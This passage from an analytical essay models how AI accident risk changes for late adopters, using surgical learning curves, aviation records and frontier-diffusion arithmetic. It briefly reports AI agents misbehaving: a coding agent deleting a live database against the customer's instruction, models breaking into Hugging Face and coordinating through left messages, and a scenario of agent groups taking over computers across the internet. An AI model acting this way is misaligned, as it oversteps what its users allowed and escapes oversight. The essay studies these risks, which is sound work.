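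Stronger AI also has to reach the places where accidents might happen. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that Anthropic widened access in October by merging Glasswing and a related programme into three access tiers. But Kapoor and Narayanan single out schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended, and call Glasswing important but insufficient. A frontier model at a large software company helps a hospital only if the hospital installs the resulting fixes or has someone to run the model on its own systems.

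Defensive AI can also cause accidents. An agent that searches a hospital's network for flaws needs broad access, and security professionals may use models with some safeguards removed. If a thousand organisations each ran such an agent with a 0.1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one such accident that year would be 63%. Organisations can lower the risk by having the agent inspect copies of their systems and a person approve each repair, but repairs are then again limited by how fast people can approve them.

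## Allowing for the adopter's own inexperience

A late adopter is still a beginner, even if warnings, safeguards and outside defences all arrive in time. It can inherit a better design, a list of known faults and written procedures, but not experience. Its staff must learn for themselves when to trust the system, what it can access in their organisation and how to spot a mistake before it becomes serious.

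A simple model separates what an adopter inherits from what it must learn. Suppose the chance of an accident on an adopter's kth task is

a + b × e^(−k/c)

Here a is the risk that comes with the technology, b is the extra risk on a beginner's first task, and c sets how many tasks it takes for that extra risk to fade. Over K tasks, the expected number of accidents is about

aK + bc × (1 − e^(−K/c))

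Let a be 1 in 10,000, b be 1 in 1,000 and c be 100. An early adopter can then expect 0.2 accidents in its first 1,000 tasks, half from the technology and half from inexperience. A late adopter whose technology is ten times safer can expect 0.11, a reduction of less than half. Over 10,000 tasks, the early adopter can expect 1.1 accidents and the late adopter 0.2, which makes the late adopter more than five times safer. Inherited safety therefore helps heavy users most and does little for an organisation that uses the system only occasionally.

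Surgery provides some of the best evidence on real beginners, because hospitals record both which technique a surgeon used and what went wrong.

### Prostate and kidney operations

*Diffusion of Surgical Innovations, Patient Safety, and Minimally Invasive Radical Prostatectomy* (Parsons, Messer and colleagues, 2014) examines operations to remove a cancerous prostate. The da Vinci robot, which a surgeon steers from a console, made it much easier to do this through small "keyhole" cuts. American surgeons performed an estimated 617 of these keyhole operations in 2003 and 37,753 in 2009.

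The researchers used a national sample representing 401,325 prostate operations over those seven years. For each year, they compared keyhole with open surgery on a standard set of preventable harms, such as accidental cuts and breathing failure after the operation, adjusting for patients' age and health. They dated the start of rapid diffusion to the first year in which keyhole operations made up at least 10% of the total, which is roughly when a technique spreads from experts to ordinary surgeons.

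| Hospitals | Start of rapid diffusion | Year of higher risk | Odds of a safety event, relative to open surgery (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2006 | 2005 | 2.0 (1.1–3.7) |
| Teaching | 2006 | 2005 | 2.7 (1.4–5.3) |
| Other | 2008 | 2007 | 2.0 (0.8–5.2) |

The bad year came just before rapid diffusion in both groups of hospitals, and the researchers found no difference between the techniques in any other year. About 1.8% of open-surgery patients had one of these harms over the whole period, so doubling the odds means a risk of about 3.5%. Parsons and colleagues think the most likely cause is that surgeons and their teams were still learning, not that the robot was faulty.

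If the result for the other hospitals is real, they had the same bad year two years after the teaching hospitals, and the lag had barely helped them. The researchers suggest that national monitoring might have caught the problems in time. But the interval for those hospitals runs from slightly safer than open surgery to five times as risky, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

Seven yearly comparisons also give luck several opportunities. With a 5% threshold, there is about a 30% chance that at least one year looks significant when nothing is wrong. The teaching hospitals' result is harder to dismiss, since luck would produce one that strong in any of seven years only about 3% of the time. (The robot's manufacturer called the data misleading, according to *Rushing to new tech can threaten patient safety*.)

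Keyhole surgery grew from 14% of prostate operations in 2007 to 60% in 2009, yet the risk in those last two years was normal, which doesn't fit the idea that more beginners simply mean more harm. Later surgeons may have had better teachers. Experienced surgeons may also have done much of the extra work, since *Diffusion and adoption of the surgical robot in urology* describes a shift towards hospitals that performed many of these operations. In that case, the average risk could be normal even if a smaller number of beginners were still risky.

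Kidney surgery is a more encouraging case. *Patient safety and the diffusion of surgical innovations* (Parsons, Palazzi and colleagues, 2013) covers operations to remove part of a kidney between 1998 and 2009. The share done by keyhole surgery more than tripled in the last three years of that period, but the odds of a safety event were 28% lower than for open surgery. The estimate for robot-assisted operations was the same, but there were too few cases to rule out chance.

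The spread of a new technique therefore does not have to reduce safety. However, the 28% is an average over the whole period. The equivalent average for prostate operations also showed no extra risk, and the bad year appeared only when the researchers looked at each year separately.

### Gallbladder operations and the surge of beginners

The harm was clearer when keyhole gallbladder surgery spread in the early 1990s. Its most feared complication is injury to the bile duct, which carries bile from the liver. According to *The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives*, this injury occurred in fewer than 0.2% of open operations but in 0.5–1.5% of early keyhole operations. Most surgeons had learned the technique on a course of one to three days and then started operating without structured supervision.

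*The Learning-Curve for Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Meyers, 1995) covers 55 surgeons who performed 8,839 of these operations and caused 15 bile duct injuries. About 90% of the injuries happened in a surgeon's first 30 cases. Those early cases numbered at most 1,650 (55 surgeons × 30 cases), so their injury rate was at least 0.8%, compared with about 0.02% in later cases.

That fortyfold drop is based on one or two late injuries and is probably too large to be typical. Gibbs and Auerbach's *Learning Curves for New Procedures* describes a Belgian study in which the rate of bile duct injury fell from 1.3% in a surgeon's first 50 cases to 0.35% later, a little under fourfold. Some surgeons still injured a bile duct after more than 100 cases, so practice does not remove every error.

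A surge in adoption can raise the average risk even if no individual gets worse. At the Belgian rates, the average injury rate is about 0.45% when beginners perform a tenth of all operations and about 0.83% when they perform half. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that the technique had become more dangerous, although only the mix of surgeons had changed.

Experience with one operation also transfers poorly to another. Gibbs and Auerbach put the threshold for competence in keyhole gallbladder surgery at 15–20 cases. Surgeons who later took up a keyhole operation for acid reflux mostly had basic keyhole skills already, but still needed 25–30 cases to become proficient.

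More recently, Sheetz, Thumma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy*, followed 4,443 American surgeons who used a robot for a familiar operation, gallbladder removal, from 2010 to 2019. By 2010, keyhole gallbladder surgery was routine and the robot had been on the market for about a decade. Even so, the researchers estimated that a surgeon would need 300 to 450 robotic operations to match the bile duct injury rate of ordinary keyhole surgery. About 87% of the surgeons did fewer than ten.

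Most of them were therefore beginners for the whole study, and a patient who was treated by one in 2019 gained little from the robot's years on the market. *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a review, is more hopeful. It finds better results in newer groups of patients and attributes them more to supervision and hospital support than to the choice of equipment. Both accounts can be true if support was good at specialist centres and scarce elsewhere.

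### When latecomers start safely

Supervision appears to shorten the dangerous period. Gibbs and Auerbach describe a Japanese comparison in which eight surgeons began keyhole gallbladder surgery with ten supervised operations each, while eight others had only two training sessions. Over the next 21 months, the supervised group had major complications in 0.5% of operations, compared with 2% for the other group.

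Few studies directly compare the first cases of early and late adopters. *The laparoscopic learning curve* (Lekawa, Shapiro and colleagues, 1995) is a very small one. Two senior surgeons who introduced keyhole gallbladder surgery in 1990–91, assisting each other, had two complications in their first 47 cases. Two trainees who started in 1992–93 with experienced teachers had three in their first 46, although many more of their patients had acutely inflamed gallbladders. The trainees did about as well as the senior surgeons despite having far less general experience, but with so few cases the study could have missed even a large difference.

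The best evidence that latecomers can start safely comes from heart valve replacement. Doctors can replace a worn valve without open-heart surgery by passing a new one through an artery on a thin tube. Russo, McCabe and colleagues (2019), in *Case Volume and Outcomes After TAVR With Balloon-Expandable Prostheses*, analyzed 61,949 of these procedures by their order within each hospital. Across all three generations of one manufacturer's valve, outcomes improved until about a hospital's 200th case. They found no learning curve for the third generation alone, even at hospitals that had never used this kind of valve.

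In *Volume-Outcome Relationship With Newer-Generation TAVR Devices*, the cardiologist Jeffrey Zimmet attributes these hospitals' results more to gentler techniques, specialist training and intensive supervision paid for by manufacturers than to the better valve. The one warning sign was that, among hospitals with no experience of any such procedure, those doing two or fewer a month had somewhat more damage to patients' blood vessels, a result just short of statistical significance.

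Other studies of the procedure disagree about how dangerous beginners were in its early years. Cardiovascular Business' *Initial learning curve, annual case volume key in TAVR outcomes* covers 16 hospitals where the first 75 patients were almost four times as likely to die within 30 days as those treated after the 300th case. TCTMD's *In the Early Days of TAVR, No Mortality Penalty for Patients Treated* describes a study in which hospitals outside the original trials did about as well as those inside them, with no sign of a learning curve. Its researchers pointed to the regulation and supervision that accompanied the technique's spread.

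Patients still face some extra risk at hospitals that do few procedures. ACC's *Higher TAVR Volume Associated With Lower Complications, Not Lower Failure to Rescue* (2026) covers 487,159 patients at 808 American hospitals. At hospitals that did fewer procedures, the odds of a major complication were 19% higher and the odds of death within 30 days were 12% higher. These differences are small compared with the fourfold difference among early beginners, which suggests that late adoption with good support can remove most of the extra risk.

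### Jet airliners after the Comet

Aviation shows how much safety an adopter can inherit through design. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954 because repeated pressurisation had cracked their cabins. Investigators reproduced the failure by repeatedly pressurising a cabin in a water tank. Manufacturers designed later jets to withstand this kind of damage, so airlines that bought those jets got the safer design with the aircraft.

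Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives each airplane type's rate of fatal crashes that damaged the airplane beyond repair.

| Aircraft | Fatal losses per million departures |
|---|---|
| Retired types, including the Comet, 707 and DC-8 | 3.04 |
| Boeing 727 | 0.72 |
| Boeing 737-600 to 737-900 | 0.08 |
| Airbus A320 family, before the NEO | 0.07 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 0.27 |

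Design does not explain all of the more than fortyfold gap between the retired types and the A320, because airports, navigation and pilot training also improved over those decades. It is fairer to compare designs over the same years. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) puts the ten-year average at 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights for fourth-generation jets and 0.12–0.14 for third-generation ones.

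Fourth-generation jets have flight computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits even if the pilot makes a mistake. Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports that this helped cut fatal accidents from loss of control in flight by 91% compared with the third generation. Airbus has an interest in this claim because it sells these aircraft, but the explanation is plausible. The protection works for a new airline's pilots from their first flight.

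Airlines still differ in ways that buying a newer jet does not fix. InTravelReport (2026) gives accident rates for 2025 from IATA, the airlines' trade association. Airlines on IATA's safety audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights, and the rest had 2.55. Some of that gap may reflect older aircraft or worse airports, but the whole gap is almost as large as the one between the two generations of jet.

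The 737 MAX shows the danger of leaving a known fault for each operator to manage. Two of the planes, flown by different airlines, crashed less than five months apart after the same automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down. After the first crash, Boeing sent airlines instructions for handling the fault but did not change the system. The second airline therefore had the instructions while still flying planes with the fault.

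### What an AI adopter still has to learn

Surgical learning curves probably overstate the problem of inexperience for AI in one respect, because a model's trained skills come with every copy, while a surgeon's skill cannot be copied. The hundredth company to run a coding agent gets one as good as the first company did, or a better one if it waited for a newer model.

Each adopter still has to handle permissions, oversight and staff training itself. An agent may be able to write a database command but lack the information that the company keeps its backups in the same account as its live data. Someone at the company has to decide which accounts the agent can use, which actions need approval and who can switch it off. The person approving those actions also has to learn which of the agent's confident explanations to doubt.

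Providers can build some of this local knowledge into their products. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it to make no changes. Replit then began automatically separating test databases from live ones, which customers previously had to know to do themselves. A company that connects a downloaded model to its own database still has to set up that separation.

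Experience with older models can mislead, much as surgeons skilled in one keyhole operation were not fully prepared for the next. UK AISI's incident in July 2026 happened partly because its experienced testers relied on a judgement about internet access they had made for earlier models. Newcomers without a security team are unlikely to do better.

AI agents also work faster than their users learn. A surgeon finds out fairly soon how most operations went, but an agent can finish thousands of tasks before anyone checks one. In the model at the start of this section, a beginner's extra accidents add up to at most b × c, or 0.1 with the figures used there, which assume that the staff learn from every task. If they review only one task in a hundred, c rises from 100 tasks to 10,000, and the expected number of extra accidents rises from 0.1 to 10. The closest equivalent to a surgeon's first supervised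 cases is to start slowly, with a person checking each result.

It is less clear who would supervise late adopters of AI. Valve manufacturers paid for experts to attend hospitals' first procedures because the hospitals were their customers. The provider of a closed model has a similar reason to help its larger customers, and can see how they use the model. The developer of an open-weight model usually has no contract with the people who download it and may not know who they are. Late adopters who run open-weight models themselves are therefore more like the surgeons who took a weekend course than the hospitals that adopted the third-generation valve.

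Nobody has measured a learning curve for organisations that deploy AI agents. In most of the surgical studies, a beginner's risk ranged from no detectable difference to about four times an experienced surgeon's, so multiplying a late adopter's hazard by one to four for its first months is a reasonable guess. The multiplier applies only if the starting hazard comes from experienced holders. If better technology halves that hazard and inexperience doubles it, the newcomer starts with the same hazard the experienced holders had. If the starting hazard comes from the first holders' early months, it already includes the effect of inexperience, so no multiplier is needed and the newcomer keeps the full benefit of the better technology.

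## Allowing for a frontier that keeps moving

Even an experienced late adopter becomes something of a beginner again when it moves to a stronger model. Adopting late lowers the accident risk of a fixed capability, but few adopters stop at one. In December 2026, a host that always trails the frontier by six months has roughly the abilities that the best closed models had in June. Engineers have had a year to study what frontier models could already do in December 2025, but only six months to study anything that first appeared in June. When the host upgrades again in June 2027, its newest abilities will again be only six months old.

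Suppose engineers need L months to learn how to run each new capability safely, and a follower trails the leader by D months. At any moment, the leader is running L months' worth of progress that nobody can yet handle safely, and the follower is running L − D months' worth. If L is nine and D is six, the follower's exposure stays at a third of the leader's as long as both keep upgrading. If the follower stopped upgrading, it would have no such exposure left after three months. If L is 36 and D is still six, the follower's exposure is five-sixths of the leader's, so trailing by six months hardly helps.

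### Why followers catch up without overtaking

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why old capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead. Better chips mean that a dollar buys more computing, and better training methods mean that the same computing produces a better model. In a longer 2023 version of the paper, they write a model's performance as

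p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money invested, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions improve with time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, which benefits leaders as much as anyone.

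Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with a large investor, a smaller company and an individual, each with a constant budget. At first, none of them can train a model with a dangerous "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches it first, then the company, then the individual. Meanwhile, the large investor's budget keeps buying better models. In Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, the large investor has already reached a more dangerous Capability Y by the time the company reaches X.

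Their figures allow a rough calculation. If chips double in value for money every two years and better methods halve the computing needed every nine months, the cost of a fixed capability halves about every six and a half months. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget then reaches the capability about 22 months after the leader. (The nine-month figure is for image recognition, so language models may differ.)

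The measured lag of about six months is much shorter than the simple model predicts, even though Anthropic has outspent some Chinese developers more than tenfold. The simple model assumes that actors use only AI models they have trained themselves, so it leaves out distillation and downloaded weights, which help followers catch up. It also leaves out factors that help the leaders, who keep some of their methods secret and have raised their budgets quickly. GPT-4 reportedly cost $100 million, roughly twenty times the estimate for GPT-3.

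Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will usually encounter dangerous capabilities first. New kinds of accident should therefore mostly start with these leaders, as the 2026 break-ins did. Late adopters can learn from those accidents, but by the time they do, the leaders may be having different kinds of accident.

There are exceptions. Some dangerous capabilities need little computing power. AlphaFold, for example, used about a thousandth as much as GPT-3. Developers may also not discover a dangerous ability until after a model is widely available. Individuals and small research groups have more varied interests than large companies, so they will try uses that no leader has tested. An accident that depends on an unusual use could easily happen to a late adopter first.

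### Three ways progress erodes the discount

New capabilities bring new failures. The models that broke into Hugging Face left messages for one another and worked as a group. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, points out that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents at all. No amount of care with those models would have produced a record of how groups of agents go wrong. (Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive.)

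Old safeguards can also stop working on stronger systems. For instance, UK AISI's earlier judgement about internet access did not hold for Mythos 5. Tests become less useful too, because a test that every new model passes no longer shows which of them is more dangerous. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved. Last year's tests may therefore give a late adopter little protection.

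Faster progress leaves less time to learn about each step. In the earlier example, safety learning takes nine months and the follower trails the leader by six. If progress doubles in speed but learning still takes nine months, the leader's exposure doubles from nine months' worth of progress at the old pace to 18. If the follower stays the same distance behind in ability, its lag shrinks to three months and its exposure rises from three months' worth to 12. Its exposure is then two-thirds of the leader's instead of one-third, so its discount has halved even though it is no more careless than before.

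### How fast the frontier is moving

The most dramatic evidence of acceleration comes from pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026, OpenAI published a version of this measure, called log-perplexity, for the models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

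Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to log-perplexity data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

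This does not mean that abilities are improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the measure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later stages of training. The steep line may also be a one-off. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once. That explanation fits the timing, and if it is right, the line should flatten once OpenAI has caught up.

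According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tentatively suggests that two broader indices of ability show no matching break because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

Measures of ability suggest that progress has roughly doubled in speed. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.5 months among recent models, compared with METR's earlier estimate of seven months. METR also studied Anthropic from the inside. Its central estimate, reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.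 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check these findings.

A less alarming explanation for the same doubling is that Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that each company's progress roughly doubled in speed once, OpenAI's in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, but finds none on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

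Both explanations are consistent with the present speed of progress, but they have different implications for the future. Progress may speed up again and shrink the discount further if the cause is AI's contribution to research, but it may not if the cause is reasoning training. In either case, the doubling in the example above is close to the best current estimate.

### Slowing the frontier on purpose

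Developers could restore some learning time by slowing down, but they have few ways to do so together. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to pace progress deliberately.

Anthropic then tried it alone. At the end of November, Amodei (2026) disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter on that post asked whether Anthropic had merely finished one round of pretraining and would use the chips for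 later stages of training anyway.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time such measures gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the results, including those for a waiting period during which a company may not use a new model for AI research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, and Amodei proposes a legally required period of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

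| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The pretraining delay gains so little time because other research continues, though Lifland thinks 2–3 days is slightly too low. A waiting period gains more, but researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All five estimates are very uncertain, and they come from the same group's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Still, the reasoning is sound, since pausing one activity for six weeks does not stop all progress for that time.

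Limits can also redirect research. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes drawbacks to limiting pretraining loss. This measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's concern that companies under such a limit would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, or use the time to find better ways to train.

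A pause by one leader has mixed effects for late adopters. Followers that keep working get closer to the leader, so any new capability will reach them sooner after it first appears, but everyone has slightly longer to prepare before it appears. A pause by all developers would give the same preparation time without shortening the lag. Preparation helps only if engineers can learn something useful about the next models from current ones.

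### Whether lessons carry over to stronger models

In his September essay, Amodei compares studying the alignment of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes today's models show enough relevant failures that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. This view is convenient for him because his company sells those models, but the 2026 incidents did reveal failures that earlier models were too weak to produce.

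How much this helps depends on what share of the lessons still apply. Let an unfamiliar capability carry a hazard of 1% and a well-understood one 0.1%. If a fraction s of the lessons carries over, the next capability starts with a hazard of

(1 − s) × 1% + s × 0.1%

The figure is 0.55% if half the lessons carry over and 0.19% if nine-tenths do. Even partial carry-over therefore makes a large difference, and it benefits both leaders and followers.

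The evidence so far suggests that lessons from older models partly apply to newer ones. In Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 attack, its newer models still did severe harm, though less than half as often. Basic precautions such as restricting an agent's access probably stay useful longest, because they depend least on how the model behaves. Judgements that a particular model is too weak to do damage go out of date soonest. Lessons from today's models, which hide their intentions badly, may not apply to a system that can hide them well.

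Accidents may also become more damaging as they become less likely. Amodei argues that a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could have done catastrophic harm. He worries that within 6–12 months such a group could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If lessons from earlier models cut the chance of an accident tenfold, but each accident does a hundred times as much damage, expected harm still rises tenfold.

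Stronger models can help with defence too. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders' models to protect best against individuals with small budgets, and less well against states or large companies whose models are nearly as good. Even when their models are no longer much better, leaders can still run many more copies. But this defence is weakest against the accidents that matter most. If advanced models are hard to control, defenders cannot safely rely on them, and developers who put safety ahead of capability may lose some of their lead over careless rivals.

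### If returns to computing power diminish

The frontier's lead may not keep growing. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026) summarises work by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson on "meek models", which developers train on small budgets. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson compare a leader whose spending grows 3.6-fold each year with a follower who always spends $1,000. Each further increase in computing improves predictions by less, so the leader's advantage first grows and then shrinks.

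A simplified version shows why. Take the avoidable part of a model's loss to be proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is the effective computing used in training and 0.15 is an illustrative value. Better methods double the value of computing every eight months, as the researchers assume, and better chips double it every two years. The follower's effective computing then grows fourfold a year and the leader's 14.4-fold. If both start with an avoidable loss of 100, the gap between them after t years is

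100 × (4^(−0.15t) − 14.4^(−0.15t))

| Years from the start | Gap in loss | Follower's diffusion lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 6 months |
| 3.4 | 24 (the peak) | 1.6 years |
| 10 | 11 | 4.8 years |
| 20 | 2 | 9.6 years |

The two columns diverge after the peak. The follower's model becomes almost as good as the leader's, but the follower reaches each new level of performance after a longer delay. The late-adopter argument would be much stronger in this case, because engineers would have years to study a capability before it became cheap, and the leaders' next models would bring fewer surprises. The MIT brief similarly argues that large companies can design safety procedures before powerful models become ubiquitous.

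There are good reasons to doubt that this describes the next few years. The lag in hacking ability has been shrinking rather than growing, partly because real followers have rising budgets and can copy. OpenAI's loss has recently fallen faster, although diminishing returns would suggest a slowdown. Models with equal loss can also differ in ability. Lorica points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new training methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. A follower with $1,000 would then gain less from them than the calculation assumes.

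The MIT researchers acknowledge that new methods or training on synthetic data could break the pattern, and that small advantages can still matter a lot in direct competition. Diminishing returns are a plausible reason to expect late adoption to become safer eventually, but they don't justify applying a larger discount in 2026.

### When the first accident is catastrophic

All of this assumes that the world survives the leaders' accidents in good enough shape to learn from them. Let q be the chance that the first holder of a capability causes an irreversible catastrophe, and r the chance that later holders cause one if the first does not. The total chance is

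q + (1 − q) × r

If q is 1%, lowering r from 20% to 5% by making late adopters safer cuts the total from about 21% to 6%. If q is 60%, the same improvement cuts it only from 68% to 62%. In the second case, the late-adopter argument may be entirely correct, but making late adopters safer would still make little difference because most of the danger comes from the first few holders.

A leader could avoid that outcome by recognising the danger and not deploying the model. But as Pilz and colleagues point out, falling costs would still let more developers build such a model, which makes it much more likely that someone eventually will. Even if that developer arrived years after the leader and had read every report on earlier models, it would be the first to run this one and would have nobody else's accidents to learn from.

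## Calculating the combined risk

Each test changes a number, and a calculation can combine these numbers. Its inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured an AI holder's hazard or how quickly it falls.

Suppose five actors acquire the same fixed capability at month 0, 15 more at month 6 and another 80 at month 12. Each actor risks an accident only once, when it acquires the capability. The risk is 1% for each of the first five and halves every six months as warnings, safeguards and defences spread.

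| Arrival | Holders | Hazard of each | Expected accidents | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 15% |
| Month 6 | 15 | 0.5% | 0.075 | 23% |
| Month 12 | 80 | 0.25% | 0.2 | 62% |

The chance of at least one accident is

1 − 0.99^5 × 0.995^15 × 0.9975^80 ≈ 28%

Without the discount for late adopters, the estimated combined risk would be 63%, so the discount lowers the estimate by more than half. If the first five holders had remained the only ones, the risk would have been just 4.9%. Each of the 80 latecomers has a quarter of the accident risk that each of the first five has, but together they account for most of the expected accidents.

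The combined risk depends a good deal on arrival dates. If someone publishes the weights at month 6 and all 95 later holders download them at once, the risk rises to 41%. The result also depends on giving each holder only one chance of an accident. If every holder had a new chance every six months, at the hazard level of that time, the risk would reach 33% by month 12 and eventually level off at about 48%.

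### How fast the hazard falls

The halving time affects the answer most, and it is also the input with the least evidence behind it.

| Time for the hazard to halve | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 13% |
| 6 months | 28% |
| 8 months | 35% |
| 18 months | 49% |
| 10 years | 61% |
| Never | 63% |

The eight-month figure comes from Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an economic model of competing developers. In the model, the hazard of losing control of AI falls as e^(−S), where S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of research at the usual level adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies the hazard by 0.36, equivalent to halving it about every eight months. Gan chose this rate to match a forecasting group's judgement of how much regulation would reduce the risk, so it is based on opinion. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*,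 which uses the same rate, a developer that moved all its computing power to safety research, instead of the usual 5%, would still need 2.9 months for each halving, so twenty times the effort would make learning less than three times as fast.

In aviation, MIT News' *Study* reports that a passenger's risk of death per boarding has halved about every ten years since the late 1960s. At that pace, waiting a year reduces the risk by only about 7%. A new technology with obvious faults should improve faster at first, but halving its risk every few months would still be exceptional.

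The same aviation data suggest that assuming a single hazard for all late adopters is too simple. In 2018–2022, passengers in the countries with the worst safety records were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the best group. If one late adopter in ten were 36.5 times as dangerous as the careful other nine, the group's average hazard would be about four and a half times that of its careful members, enough to cancel a fourfold discount estimated from the careful members alone.

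### When holders multiply faster than hazard falls

The example's main lesson can be written as a general condition. Let a be the capability's age. If the number of holders grows as e^(ga) and each one's hazard falls as e^(−λa), the accident rate is proportional to

e^(ga) × e^(−λa) = e^((g−λ)a)

Here λ is the rate at which the hazard falls, not the failure rate of a fault, and g is the rate at which the number of holders grows. The accident rate falls only when λ exceeds g, so the hazard must halve faster than the number of holders doubles. In the example, the number of holders grows twentyfold in a year, doubling about every 2.8 months, while the hazard takes six months to halve. Each wave of adopters therefore adds more expected accidents than the one before.

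Forecasts of model numbers give a rough idea of g. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The number doubles in under eight months at first and in about 13 months later. With Gan's eight-month halving time, the accident rate would stay roughly level in the first year and then halve about every 20 months.

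But the number of models can be a poor estimate of the number of holders. Epoch AI does not count retrained versions separately, and one open-weight model can gain hundreds of hosts in a day. No realistic λ is large enough to match such a rapid increase.

The growth is also concentrated behind the frontier. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that the number of models above a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, would rise from about 30 in April 2025 to 165 by the end of 2028. They expected the number of models released each year with at least a tenth of the training compute of the largest run to stay at about 14 to 16. The discount therefore matters most for older capabilities, which account for nearly all the new holders.

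The number of holders of any capability eventually stops growing. Once adoption slows enough for g to drop below λ, the accident rate starts to fall, so the condition determines when accidents peak.

The number of developers can also affect how dangerous each one is. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two competing developers, 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan assumes that the total hazard at any shared speed is the same however many developers there are, so the whole increase comes from developers racing harder when they have more rivals. If each developer instead adds its own fixed hazard, more rivals do not always make developers race harder, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

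### A floor that learning does not remove

Some of the hazard may never go away. If f is the part that no learning removes and p₀ is the starting hazard, the hazard at age a is

f + (p₀ − f) × e^(−λa)

With a floor of 0.1%, the risk in the example rises only from 28% to 33%. The floor matters more as the number of holders grows. A thousand holders who have all reached 0.1% have the same combined risk, 63%, as a hundred holders at 1%. For any floor f above zero, about 0.69/f holders are enough for an even chance of an accident, however long they waited.

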